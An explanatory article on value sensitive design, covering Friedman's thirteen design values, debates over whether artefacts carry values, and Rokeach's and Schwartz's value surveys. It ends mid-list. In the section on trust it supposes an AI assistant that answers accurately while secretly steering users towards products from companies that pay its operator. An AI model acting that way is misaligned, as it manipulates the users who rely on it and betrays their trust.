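# Lists of human values for technology design, and how they map onto the behaviour of AI systems

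## What a value is and how a technology can support or hinder one

A list of human values for technology design names values such as privacy, trust and human welfare, and briefly defines each one. Designers consult such lists when deciding what a product should do and whom it might harm. One list, with thirteen entries, comes from value sensitive design, a method for accounting for human values throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman, a researcher in human–computer interaction at the University of Washington, developed the method with colleagues for systems whose behaviour engineers specify in detail. AI companies now also write down values for their models, which acquire most of their behaviour in training.

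### Two senses of the word

*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) defines a value as what a person or group considers important in life. Designers use the word in this wide sense, rather than the narrow one in which a computer's value is its price. The paper's examples include friendship, education, clean air, morning tea and nice manners. Under this definition, a researcher can learn someone's values by asking and watching them. The definition covers almost anything people care about, but in practice value sensitive design gives most attention to values with ethical importance.

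In *Design for values*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2024) accepts that wording as a broad characterisation but points to a gap in it. Some people find it important to treat others differently because of their gender, race or age, so on the first definition discrimination is one of their values. This does not make discrimination valuable, nor does it mean that the designer of, say, a website for renting flats should add a filter for it. Van de Poel concludes that the values at issue in design are those that people have reason to value, whether or not they do.

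The choice between the two senses changes what a designer does with interview results. If values are whatever people consider important, the designer can take them directly from the interviews, but then a prejudiced majority can get its prejudice into the specification. If values are what people have reason to consider important, somebody has to judge the reasons, and a designer who does so alone may only replace the public's prejudices with their own. Van de Poel proposes that stakeholders and designers examine the stated values together, in a moral deliberation that stays open to values nobody has mentioned. This gives them a procedure for discussing their disagreements, though they may not resolve them.

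Friedman's group also goes beyond the descriptive sense. One of its projects concerned UrbanSim, a simulation that forecasts how a city will develop over twenty years or more under different policies. The team committed to three moral values that the software should support: fairness, accountability and democracy. It distinguished these from stakeholder values, such as walkable neighbourhoods, property rights or space for business expansion, which matter to some residents but not others. Because the team was committed to democracy, the model was not to favour or rule out any set of stakeholder values in advance. *About VSD*, a web page on the method, also treats the designers' own values as a separate category.

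### Values, preferences, norms and ease of use

Valuing is an attitude, and a value is what the attitude is about. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) distinguishes an endorsement from what can be endorsed, so fairness is the same value whoever endorses it. A preference ranks particular options, and a value can be the basis for that ranking. This fits the definition in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (Miller, 2021), where a value is any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, either by how much people want them or by how things ought to be.

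Researchers usually have to ask why a person holds a preference to find the value behind it. Friedman and colleagues describe an older person judging a video system that lets relatives check in. The person does not mind the family knowing that there are visitors, but does not want them to know who the visitors are. When the researcher asks why, the person says that there might be a new friend, and that this is none of the family's business. The objection to this feature comes from a concern for privacy.

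An engineer still needs more than the word "privacy" to know what to build. A norm is a rule for how to respond to a value in a given setting. Here, one norm might be that relatives are allowed to know that the resident has company, but not who is visiting. A design requirement is a property specific enough to check a design against, such as that the system sends relatives only a blurred picture in which they cannot recognise a face. Van de Poel arranges values, norms and design requirements in a hierarchy.

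Ease of use is a different matter from all of these. A usable system is easy to learn, behaves consistently and recovers well from errors, and it may still be one that nobody should build. Friedman and colleagues take an example from the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, who in 1993 imagined a computer system for catching fraud among people who apply for unemployment benefits. It asks applicants numerous personal questions and looks for inconsistencies in the answers. The system could earn high usability scores while people rejected it as an invasion of privacy. (The list of thirteen does include "universal usability", but that value concerns whether all people can use information technology successfully, which a pleasant interface for some of them does not secure.)

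Nielsen's system was imaginary, but in the Dutch child benefit scandal, algorithms wrongly classified real parents as fraudulent. *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design* (Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen, 2024) attributes this to illegitimate use of personal information. A test of how easily officials could use the software would not have caught the problem.

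### Value sensitive design

People have worried since the early decades of computing that engineers ask too narrow a question. In the 1950s Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued that technology could help make people better and society more just if people took control of it and stopped worshipping their gadgets. In 1972 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum complained that his contemporaries had stopped asking whether a thing was good and asked only whether it would work. Several research fields took up parts of the problem, including computer ethics, which analysed the values at stake, and participatory design, which brought democratic values into the development of workplace systems. Friedman's work in the 1990s, including a 1996 paper with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on bias in computer systems, led to a general method for any value and for settings beyond the workplace,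 such as homes, schools and public life. Van de Poel dates the method's beginnings to the 1980s and now groups it with privacy-by-design, value-based engineering and similar approaches under the name "design for values".

Designers using the method start by asking whom a system affects. Direct stakeholders are the people and organisations that interact with the system or its output. Indirect stakeholders are everyone else its use affects. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records. Designers of these systems have often focused on direct stakeholders such as doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurers, and paid too little attention to patients, who are indirect stakeholders because their privacy is at risk even though they never use the system. The labels describe roles, so the same person can move between them or hold both. A patient who logs in to read her own file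 is a direct stakeholder at that moment, and an urban planner who runs UrbanSim for the city where he lives is both at once.

Researchers sometimes find indirect stakeholders only by looking for them. Kahn, Friedman and colleagues tested whether a large screen with a live view of the plaza outside could stand in for an office window. The screen affected both the office workers and the passers-by it displayed, who did not know they were on it, so the researchers surveyed 750 people in the plaza and interviewed another 30. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, and this held whether one person or millions would see the picture. With some designs, nearly everyone is an indirect stakeholder of some kind, so Friedman and colleagues advise designers to prioritise people whom the system affects strongly and large groups whom it affects somewhat.

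The work consists of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, and designers move back and forth among them. In conceptual investigations, they consider who the stakeholders are, which values are at stake, what each value means and how to trade values off against each other. In empirical investigations, they study people through interviews, surveys, experiments or measurements, which can show that people don't always act as they say they do. In technical investigations, they study how a technology's existing mechanisms help or hinder a value, and which other mechanisms would support it better.

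A project on browser cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor, used all three.

- The researchers began with the concept of informed consent. Drawing on the Belmont Report, a set of American guidelines for research on human subjects, they settled on five criteria: disclosure of benefits and harms, comprehension, voluntariness, competence, and a clear opportunity to agree or decline.
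- They then held two browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, against these criteria over a five-year period that began in 1995. Cookies had become more visible and users had gained more ways to refuse them. Yet in 1999, as in 1995, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie and disclosed nothing about it.
- Next they redesigned the Mozilla browser, so that a sidebar showed each cookie in colour as a site set it and the user could deal with it on the spot.
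- Evaluations with users during this work led to a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. People who face too many requests for consent grow numb to them, and end up accepting or declining by rote.

The last step changed the concept the project had started with. An early version had supported consent at the expense of usability, which put consent itself at risk.

### Whether artefacts carry values

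Value sensitive design presupposes that a technology's features affect values. Most philosophers of technology reject the opposing view, that a technology is neither good nor bad and only its uses are, but many people hold it, at least in conversation. On this view, a knife is neither good nor bad, though someone can use it to peel an orange for a starving person or to kill an innocent one. Heyndels finds the same view in the linguist Noam Chomsky, who applied it to hammers, and in the mathematician Hannah Fry, who extended it to algorithms.

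Joseph Pitt's *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014) is the main explicit defence of the view that artefacts do not contain values, except in a trivial sense. Miller reconstructs the argument from two premises. The first is that if artefacts contained values in more than a trivial sense, we could identify those values empirically from the artefacts. The second is that we cannot. Pitt uses the plans of a road bridge as an example. The plans give the clearance height and the depth of the roadbed as numbers, and nothing on the paper marks one as a human value and the other as mere engineering. Pitt also asks whose values an artefact would contain, because the same football stadium can represent prestige to a university's president and a step towards a professional career to a player.

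Pitt chose a bridge because of a famous case. Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses had deliberately built the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses, to keep Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport from reaching the beaches. Other scholars have since disputed the history. Heyndels thinks this dispute matters less than one might expect, because Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute that. Someone could still hold a weaker thesis, that artefacts do embody values but always conflicting ones that cancel out, although it is unclear how anyone would work out whether they do.

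Miller disputes both premises. A value may be present without being noticeable, and some designs work because the value goes unnoticed. An open ban on beach visitors would have met opposition, while a low bridge attracts no attention. Values can also be studied empirically. Under Miller's test, an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, if performing the function well requires certain physical features, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. City benches with high bars that stop homeless people from lying down probably meet this test. To address whose values artefacts embody, Miller compares them with money. A five-dollar bill depends on shared belief, but it remains a five-dollar bill even if a few people do not believe in it.

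Heyndels is not persuaded by the attack on the first premise and focuses on the second. Pitt finds no values in the bridge, Heyndels argues, because he describes it as stone, pavement and measurements. But people made the bridge for a purpose, and investigators can establish functions empirically, as they do in biology and the social sciences. This seems the better reply because it explains Pitt's failure to find values and does not require concrete to have invisible properties.

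The view opposite to neutrality is that designers build values into a technology, which then carries them. Sea dikes fit this view well. As Miller reports, van de Poel and Peter Kroes observe that a dike's function, protection from flooding, can hardly be separated from the value of safety, whereas a knife's function is clearly distinct from the ends it may serve. Most products are more like the knife in this respect.

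Friedman and colleagues call their position interactional. A technology's features make some values easier to realise and others harder, and what happens within those limits depends on its users' goals. A screwdriver is made for turning screws and can also pry things open or dig up weeds, but it doesn't work as a ladle. An online calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail supports accountability in an organisation and makes privacy difficult, though staff can keep some privacy by entering vague titles.

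This middle position is the most defensible one for design work. With the cookie default, newcomers who never opened the settings accepted cookies from every site, whatever they would have wanted, and a different default would have changed the result for the same people. Pitt could answer that the browser merely had an effect, and that the value lay in the people who cared about privacy. The dispute would then be about what to call the effect, and both sides could still agree that designers should attend to that effect. The wording still matters because, as Heyndels notes, developers can use the claim of neutrality to evade responsibility for what their products do.

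### Intended, embodied and realised values

If the way people use a technology helps decide the outcome, the designers' good intentions are not enough to judge it by. *Intended* values are those the designers aim at. *Embodied* values are those the designers built the technology to support, and that it does support when people use it as planned. *Realised* values are those that come about in actual use.

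The three can differ at either step. A team may intend informed consent but produce a browser that hides the facts users need, so the design does not embody the value. Or the browser may explain everything, but users who are tired of questions click the explanations away, so the design embodies informed consent but hardly anyone gives it. Van de Poel describes a similar failure with products designed for sustainability. They consume less energy and so cost less to run, but people then use them more and the saving disappears. Better instructions may be enough when people use a sound design carelessly. They will not fix a browser that hides the facts, and the energy example may require measures outside the product.

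Philosophers disagree about whether a design can embody a value that nobody intended. Tying embodiment to the designers' aims has the advantage that a kitchen knife does not embody murder just because someone could use it to kill. Heyndels, however, allows harmful functions to count even if the designers did not intend them. That rule is more useful for a system that keeps causing the same unintended damage.

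Researchers have begun to apply the distinction to AI. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from two AI ethics conferences, reports a significant gap between the intended, embodied and realised values of AI systems. One of its examples, from Ferrario and Loi (2022), is explainability. Designers add explanations to help users interpret a system's outputs and manage its risks, but the explanations can also encourage an unjustified belief that the system deserves trust.

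A trained AI model differs from a calendar or a browser in how its behaviour comes about. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, explains the difference in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer put that function in, whereas the makers of a generative model set the conditions under which it develops and cannot say precisely why it produces one word rather than another. Programmers can likewise encode values deterministically in traditional software, while language models, according to *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025), represent them probabilistically, from large datasets. Developers may still state their intended values in writing. Askell and Carlsmith do so for Anthropic's model Claude in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), but concede that the model's behaviour might not always match the document, and add that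 training even a quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model. Training can also produce traits that no one intended. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors, a habit that OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes to the many small incentives that shape a model's behaviour. An engineer can check whether a calendar protects privacy by reading the code that controls who sees what, but has to judge a model largely by watching what it does.

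## The thirteen values of value sensitive design

Design teams tend to look for the harms they already know about. To widen the search, Friedman and colleagues included in their 2006 paper a table of thirteen values that system design often affects, each with a working definition and references. They advise designers to first write down how a system could benefit or harm each group of stakeholders, and then match those benefits and harms to values. When the match isn't obvious, the table may suggest a value the team had not considered.

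| Value | Working definition, in brief |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | People's physical, material and psychological well-being |
| Ownership and property | A right to hold, use and manage a thing or a piece of information, to earn income from it and to leave it to heirs |
| Privacy | A person's claim, entitlement or right to decide what information about them reaches others |
| Freedom from bias | Systematic unfairness to a person or group, whether it comes from society, from the technology or from later use |
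| Universal usability | Making everyone a successful user of information technology |
| Trust | Expectations between people who can feel good will, extend it to others, feel vulnerable and experience betrayal |
| Autonomy | People's ability to decide, plan and act in ways they believe will help them reach their goals |
| Informed consent | Obtaining the agreement of people who know and understand what they are agreeing to, are competent to decide and choose freely |
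| Accountability | Properties that let others trace an action to the particular person, group or institution behind it |
| Courtesy | Treating people politely and considerately |
| Identity | People's understanding of who they are over time, both what continues and what changes |
| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind |
| Environmental sustainability | Keeping ecosystems able to meet present needs without compromising future generations |

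The thirteen values are of different kinds. Privacy and property are rights, autonomy is an ability, calmness is a state of mind, and courtesy is a way of treating people. This affects how a team works with them, because a single leaked file can violate someone's privacy, whereas calmness comes in degrees, and a team might reasonably accept a little less of it to gain something else.

Some of the definitions also leave out part of what people usually mean by the word. The table's definition of accountability amounts to traceability. But in the UrbanSim project, described in the same paper, accountability meant that residents could confirm that the simulation reflected their values, judge whether it was valid and decide how much confidence to place in it. A log linking every code change to a named programmer would satisfy the table's definition but do little for those residents. Under the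 table's definition of autonomy, a shopper who hurries to buy because of a fake countdown clock is still autonomous, because she is acting in a way she believes will help her. Designers who want to rule out manipulation have to add that a person's beliefs must not come from deception.

The definitions are abstract partly because Friedman and colleagues think people everywhere hold certain values but express them differently. Inuit families living in an igloo, for example, have conventions that protect some forms of privacy, even without the separate rooms that most Western homes have. The more abstractly researchers describe a value, the more agreement they find between cultures. A general definition of privacy can therefore be useful in many countries, but designers still have to find out what counts as a violation in each one.

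### Twelve values or thirteen

Critics sometimes refer to the twelve values of value sensitive design. They are counting from an earlier version, which Friedman and Peter Kahn published in 2003 as part of a handbook chapter called "Human values, ethics, and design". It has every value in the table except courtesy, which the authors added in 2006. (In 1999 Friedman had highlighted only seven: trust, accountability, freedom from bias, access, autonomy, privacy and consent.)

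Both versions of the list remained in circulation. *Publications*, the Value Sensitive Design research group's bibliography, records a revised edition of the handbook chapter in 2008 and reprints of the 2006 paper in 2008 and 2013. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019) quotes the passage with the twelve values and reprints the table of thirteen shortly afterwards. Teachers still use the longer version. *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design* (Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues, 2024) recommends the 2006 paper as a starting point for engineering students, partly because its list shows newcomers what values are.

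In the 2003 chapter, Friedman and Kahn wrote that including the twelve values highlighted the values' ethical status, and so suggested that "they have a distinct claim on resources in the design process". Readers could take "they" to mean only those twelve, and a team could then justify spending money on calmness but not on friendship, which was not on the list. Friedman and Hendry later explained that "they" referred to human values in general, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. In 2003 design teams gave very little time or money to values of any kind, and Friedman and Kahn hoped that naming some would help to make such work legitimate. Others have since objected to starting from a list at all.

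### How the authors chose the values

Friedman and colleagues chose the first nine values, from human welfare to accountability, because these connect to two traditions in ethics. Deontology judges actions by duties and rights, which can hold even when breaking them would produce a better result. Consequentialism judges actions by their results. They do not sort the nine values between the two traditions, but privacy and informed consent fit most easily with deontology, and human welfare with consequentialism.

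They describe the other four (courtesy, identity, calmness and environmental sustainability) only as values related to system design. This explains little, because the first nine are also related to system design, as are many values they left out. The 2003 chapter gave a clearer reason for including identity, calmness and sustainability, which was to point researchers towards values that were not traditional concerns in human–computer interaction.

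A third ethical tradition, which concerns good character, hardly appears in the table. The 2006 paper counts virtue among moral matters, alongside fairness, justice and human welfare. But it mentions compassion, kindness and loyalty only as examples of values left out of the table. Courtesy comes closest, and the paper's sources for it are about moral education and teaching character in schools. Designers who begin from another tradition would probably choose different values. Friedman and Hendry mention Aimee van Wynsberghe, who has applied the method from the standpoint of care ethics, and a list made from that standpoint might well have included compassion.

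The authors' first caveat is that the values overlap. They list the values separately because each has its own vocabulary and research literature, even where two values are not fundamentally different. Calmness, for instance, is hard to separate from psychological well-being. If a quieter notification system makes people calmer, a team that records one gain for calmness and another for human welfare counts the same benefit twice.

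Values can also affect one another without overlapping. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, compare them to the threads of a spider's web, where touching one moves the rest. Friedman and Hendry give the example of American records of campaign donations. These have long been public, but people once had to travel to a government building to read them, which gave donors some privacy. Putting the records online increased transparency but reduced that privacy. Transparency and privacy are different values, so a team would be right to record both changes.

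The list is also incomplete, as perhaps any list must be. The authors name respect, love, humour, friendship and musicality among many possible additions. The list also has no entry for some values that matter in their own work. Democracy was one of the three values to which the UrbanSim team committed itself. Creativity was one of the benefits that Kahn and colleagues looked for when they put a screen in place of an office window. Security appears repeatedly in the paper's examples of value conflicts.

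Interviews can reveal other values missing from the list. Gammon and colleagues report that Zolyomi and co-workers interviewed autistic university students, and staff who support them, about teamwork in classes. The students' key values included freedom from stigma, social comfort and team cohesion. A designer could file some of these under human welfare, but would then lose the detail the interviews provided.

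### Repairing the definition of freedom from bias

The entry for freedom from bias defines bias instead. A designer who took it literally would promote systematic unfairness, though nobody is likely to do so. Defining bias is easier than defining freedom from it, because it requires no standard for when a system is fair enough.

The definition covers the three kinds of bias that Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguished in 1996. Pre-existing bias comes from society, or from the people who commission and build a system. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from choices made in building it. Emergent bias appears later, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers expected.

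UrbanSim shows how a technical choice could be unfair without prejudice. To simulate walking, the software has to divide a city into smaller areas than it needs to simulate driving. If the developers had used the larger areas to save effort, planners could have compared roads in detail but would have learned little about footpaths. Decisions based on the forecasts would then have put people who walk at a disadvantage.

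The simplest fix is to define the value as the *absence* of systematic unfairness to individuals or groups. Designers would then know to reduce unfairness, but they would still need a way to tell unfair differences in treatment from justified ones. They also cannot prove that a system is free of every bias. A working definition for UrbanSim might be that the simulation does not systematically disadvantage any group of residents without a reason the team could justify to that group, whether the disadvantage comes from the data, the model or the way planners use the results.

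With this wording, a team can compare how well the simulation represents walking, buses and cars, and ask for a reason wherever one of them is represented less well. Residents and developers may still disagree, but their disagreement will be about whether a specific reason is good enough.

The same method works for other values on the list. A designer can restate the value as a condition to bring about, then test the wording on one case that should pass and one that should fail. For autonomy, the fake countdown clock is a case that should fail.

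### Human welfare

Friedman and colleagues group physical, material and psychological well-being under the heading of welfare. The three often rise and fall together. In a 1984 study by Roger Ulrich, which Friedman and colleagues cite, patients recovered better from surgery in rooms that looked out on trees than in rooms that faced a brick wall. But the three don't always move together, so designers can't treat welfare as one quantity and measure only the easiest part.

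Kahn and colleagues' experiment with the office screen suggests that they should be more careful. Participants worked in the same office with either a window onto a nature scene, a large screen that covered the window and showed the same view live, or a blank covering over the window. The researchers measured heart rate, recorded where people looked from second to second, gave them cognitive and creative tasks, and interviewed each of them for 50 minutes.

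In the preliminary results, people looked at the screen and the real window equally often, and at both more often than at the blank covering. But when they looked for 30 seconds or longer, their bodies recovered better from mild stress with the real window. An employer who checked only how often staff looked at the screen would have thought it was as good as the window.

The parts of welfare can also conflict. People at Boeing told the researchers that engineers might like to build aeroplanes without passenger windows, because windows add cost and reduce fuel efficiency. If airlines passed on the savings, passengers would gain materially from cheaper tickets but might find the flight more unpleasant. We can't tell from the word "welfare" which matters more, so someone has to decide how much unpleasantness a lower fare is worth.

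A defender of welfare as a single value could fairly reply that people make this trade all the time. A passenger who chooses the cheaper flight has weighed comfort against money, and both contribute to how well her life goes. But her choice doesn't show the designer how to weigh them for everyone on board. A nervous flyer may need the window far more than the passenger in the next seat.

Designers are therefore safer treating human welfare as a broad category with separate parts. Friedman and colleagues do much the same when they note that an office worker's better mood might affect psychological welfare, creativity and productivity, and also physical welfare if mood affects health. UrbanSim's interface has three broad categories, economic, environmental and social, with narrower ones beneath them and measurable indicators such as the area of rural land that a city builds over each year.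 A team could divide welfare in a similar way and record each part separately for each group of stakeholders.

The heading is still useful because engineers who work on safety may think of welfare as preventing injury, and it reminds them to consider money and distress as well. But it should stay limited to these three parts. If it covered everything that makes a life go well, it would include privacy, autonomy and most of the other values on the list, and designers would get no guidance from it.

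The list also covers only people. Even its entry for sustainability treats ecosystems as something that meets people's needs. Friedman and Hendry distinguish valuing other species for what they offer humans from valuing all living things in themselves. They think both are probably relevant to design, but leave open how the method should account for nonhuman interests.

### Universal usability

Friedman and colleagues cite Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, on universal usability. The idea grew out of universal access. The US Communications Act of 1934 aimed to give people "adequate facilities at reasonable charges" for telephone, telegraph and radio, especially in rural areas. Shneiderman argued in *Universal Usability* (1999) that access was not enough for computers, because they are much more complicated to use. He pointed to a Pittsburgh project that gave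 133 people in 48 homes computers, free internet connections, training and help with problems, but they still had trouble getting online.

Shneiderman's goal of universal usability would be met when more than 90% of households successfully used information and communications services at least once a week. According to a 1998 survey he cites, 42% of American households had a computer and 26% used email or other internet services.

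"Making all people successful users" requires much more than Shneiderman's target, which leaves out up to a tenth of households and counts a household as successful even when only one person in it can use the service. If a grandson files his grandmother's tax return online, their household counts as successful although she is not a successful user herself.

Shneiderman divides the work into three challenges. Designers have to support a wide range of equipment, including old computers and slow connections. They have to accommodate people who differ in skill, age, language, income and disability. They also have to bridge the gap between what users know and what they need to know. *Universal Usability* (2000), a later version of the paper, also mentions disabling conditions such as noise and sunlight, which can affect anyone.

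Sceptics worried that designing for the least experienced users and the weakest machines would make systems worse for everyone else. Shneiderman calls this fear reasonable but thinks good design can avoid the problem. Dropped kerbs were made for wheelchair users but also help people with prams, deliveries or wheeled luggage. Web designers can similarly offer a basic page that works for everyone and add advanced features for people with better equipment. This approach addresses the worry about quality better than the worry about cost. Shneiderman acknowledges that layered designs are easy to build when developers plan them in advance but often difficult to add later, so adapting a finished product may be expensive.

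Universal usability is probably not valuable in itself. Shneiderman's arguments for it nearly all appeal to something else, such as fairness, welfare or commerce. One comes from the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, according to which everyone in a fair society would have an equal opportunity to use computing or benefit from it. Another is that people increasingly depend on online services for health care, education, tax and social security. A third is that more users mean larger markets.

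The worth of usability depends on what people get by using the system. If a town handles every request at a counter as quickly and cheaply as on its website, a resident who never learns to use the website loses very little. And a company that makes a gambling app everyone can operate may do more harm than good.

The table's wording also makes it a failure when anyone does not use a technology, although Friedman and Hendry recognise that some people refuse a technology on principle. A better definition would be that everyone who needs or wants a service can use it successfully, and that people who cannot or will not use it have another way to get what they need.

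Universal usability belongs in a list meant to remind designers what to consider, because "fairness" alone is unlikely to prompt a developer to try a benefits form on an old phone or with software that reads the screen aloud to blind users. But a team comparing two designs should not give points for universal usability and again for the fairness and welfare it brings.

### Trust

Friedman and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier to define trust. In their account, people trust others when they are vulnerable to harm from them but believe that the others would not harm them. People judge what harm they might suffer, whether the others have enough good will not to cause it, and whether a harm that does occur falls outside the trust relationship. Suppose a neighbour looks after someone's flat. The owner may be upset if a pipe bursts despite the neighbour's care, but has not been betrayed.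 It would be a betrayal for the neighbour to read the owner's letters, even if the flat were left in perfect order.

Many engineers use the word "trust" differently. *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report by the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, edited by Fred Schneider, calls systems trustworthy if they perform as expected in correctness, security, reliability, safety and survivability. On this view, people trust a computer much as they trust a lift. Friedman and colleagues think the difference is important because they see trust as fundamentally a relationship between people, though machines sometimes mediate it.

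A website may be reliable even if its owners are not trustworthy, and vice versa. An online shop may run without a fault while secretly selling its customers' addresses, and a charity's website may crash every week although its volunteers would never misuse anyone's data. If researchers only ask users whether they trust a site, they may not learn whether the owners need to repair the servers or treat their customers differently.

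Under the engineering account, developers test how often an AI assistant gives correct answers, whether attackers can make it reveal private data and whether it still works when users phrase things strangely. Users need the results to judge how far to rely on it for different tasks, since a wrong answer about a medicine can hurt someone whatever the developers intended. But such tests may not show whose interests the assistant serves. An assistant could answer every question accurately and still steer people towards products from companies that pay its operator, and users who found out would have good reason to feel betrayed.

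Baier's account highlights this problem, but it is harder to say whom the user is trusting. The table's definition requires both parties to be able to feel vulnerable and betrayed, and nobody has established that an AI assistant can. The user would therefore be trusting the people who build and run the assistant, and would want to know what they do with conversations, who pays them and how they respond when something goes wrong.

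The good will of the people behind an assistant is not enough either. Training produces much of a model's behaviour, so a company may sincerely want to help its users and still release an assistant that misleads them. Neither account of trust can replace the other, because users need both some assurance about the company's intentions and evidence of how the assistant behaves.

The table's definition is also stricter than the explanation elsewhere in the paper, where the person who trusts must be vulnerable and the one trusted must have the power to do harm and enough good will not to. Someone might argue that a machine could meet this weaker condition if training had given it a stable tendency to protect its users' interests, but it is hard to say whether such a tendency would amount to good will. Friedman and Hendry include social robots among the nonhuman entities that value sensitive design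 may need to consider, but do not say how it should consider them.

Designers have a more immediate reason to distinguish the two accounts. People judge one another's good will partly by tone, and developers can give an assistant a warm and attentive manner regardless of what the operator does with users' conversations. A friendlier voice may therefore lead users to trust the assistant more without giving them any better reason to. A team that wants to support trust should ask whether users' expectations are justified, as well as how high they are. It can also tell users what it does and doesn't promise, for instance that the assistant may get facts wrong but the company will not sell their conversations. Users would then know which failures are mistakes to expect and which are breaches of trust.

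## How lists of values are built and compared

Friedman and colleagues took most of their thirteen values from moral philosophy. Other researchers survey people about what matters to them, collect values from laws and professional codes, or use software to group passages of text by meaning. These methods produce different lists, partly because some are meant to identify what people care about and others what people ought to care about.

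### Moral philosophy and official documents

To make a list from moral philosophy, an author picks one or more ethical theories, works out what is important in each, and names and defines the resulting values. The choice of theory affects which values the author finds. In *Bridging ethics and technology design* (Bednar, 2023), students examined a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear and a telemedicine platform. They drew up a technology roadmap, a conventional product development plan, and then looked for values from the standpoints of utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology. The roadmaps concentrated on technical and economic values. Using utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism that weighs overall benefits against harms, students came up with many varied ideas. They added character traits when using virtue ethics, and with deontology they named many of the same values again, with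 an emphasis on social ones.

Bednar concludes that designers should draw on several theories. This seems right for finding values, though the students largely ignored their own criticisms when they decided whether the products deserved investment. An author who starts from a theory can explain why each value deserves attention, but can't tell from the theory whether a product's users care about that value.

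A list can also start from laws, professional codes and published principles. The list's author chooses a set of documents, marks every passage that states or implies a value, groups the passages that express the same value, and writes a definition of each value. The researchers in the cookie project did something similar on a small scale when they drew on the Belmont Report for their criteria of informed consent.

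Such a list has some authority, because a designer can point to the document behind each entry. But much of the result depends on which documents are chosen. The number of documents that mention a value is also a poor measure of its importance, since some may have copied from others. And official documents may describe the values an institution wants people to hold, rather than the values people already hold. The Chinese government, for example, promotes a set of Core Socialist Values, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*. Researchers would have to ask citizens to find out whether they hold those values.

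### Rokeach's two lists

Psychologists were surveying people's values long before designers took an interest. In 1931 Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon proposed six types of value: theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious. Milton Rokeach, who criticised this line of work, published a longer survey in 1973. He defined a value as an enduring belief that a way of behaving or a state of existence is preferable to its opposite. His survey has one list of eighteen terminal values, which are states worth reaching, such as freedom, wisdom and a world at peace, and another of eighteen instrumental values, which are ways of behaving, such as honesty, courage and politeness. Respondents rank the values on each list by their importance as guiding principles in life.

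Ranking stops people from calling everything important, but it also hides how strongly they feel. A person who barely prefers freedom to wisdom gives the same answer as someone who strongly prefers it. Rokeach wanted his 36 values to be reasonably complete and applicable in every country, but he did not claim to have shown that they were. He also said little about how values relate to one another, a gap that Schwartz later tried to fill with his own theory, according to de Wet, Wetzelhütter and colleagues (2022) in *Testing the Relative Comprehensiveness of Schwartz's Ten Value Types*.

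### Schwartz's ten values, later nineteen

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published a theory of ten basic values in 1992. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of cross-cultural research, found his theory in 34 articles, more than any other model of values.

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives his ten values from three universal needs: the biological needs of individuals, the need for people to coordinate with one another, and the need for groups to survive. Conformity, for instance, comes from the needs for coordination and group survival, because people cannot live together for long unless they restrain impulses that hurt others. Self-direction comes from a biological need for mastery and the need for some independence in dealing with other people.

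| Value (1992) | What a person who holds it aims at | Narrower values (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Unchanged |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Unchanged |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Unchanged |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
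| Security | Safety and stability for society, relationships and oneself | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking social norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Unchanged |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |
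| (none) | | Face; humility |

Schwartz wrote in 1992 that the boundaries between the ten values were arbitrary and that a better division might later replace them. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues proposed the nineteen values in the right-hand column. They looked for definitions that combined separable ideas, then checked each possible split against maps of answers from 344 samples in 83 countries and against four earlier statistical studies. They considered splitting stimulation into excitement, novelty and challenge, but found no reason to in the answers. They drew humility from questions that were meant to measure tradition but asked about modesty and accepting one's lot, and face, which means protecting one's public image, from the old definition of power.

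The finer division can show which part of one of the ten values is related to an attitude. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about the security of society were more likely to think that immigration had bad consequences, while concern for personal safety made no difference.

### How answers become a circle

Schwartz's first questionnaire asked people to rate abstract values directly. This worked less well with adolescents and people with less education, so Schwartz replaced the abstract words with short portraits. For example, a respondent reads that caring for nature is important to a certain woman, and rates how similar that woman is to her. The current version has 57 portraits, three for each of the nineteen values. The answer scale has four grades of similarity and only two of dissimilarity because people tend to see caring about values as socially desirable, as Schwartz and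 Cieciuch (2021) explain in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*.

Researchers turn the answers into a map in four steps.

1. They average each person's answers for each value and subtract that person's average over all the questions. Someone who rates everything highly then no longer seems to care more about everything, and the scores show which values matter most to that person.
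2. They calculate the correlation between every pair of values across all respondents. It is positive if people who give extra weight to one value tend to give extra weight to the other, and negative if they tend to give the other less.
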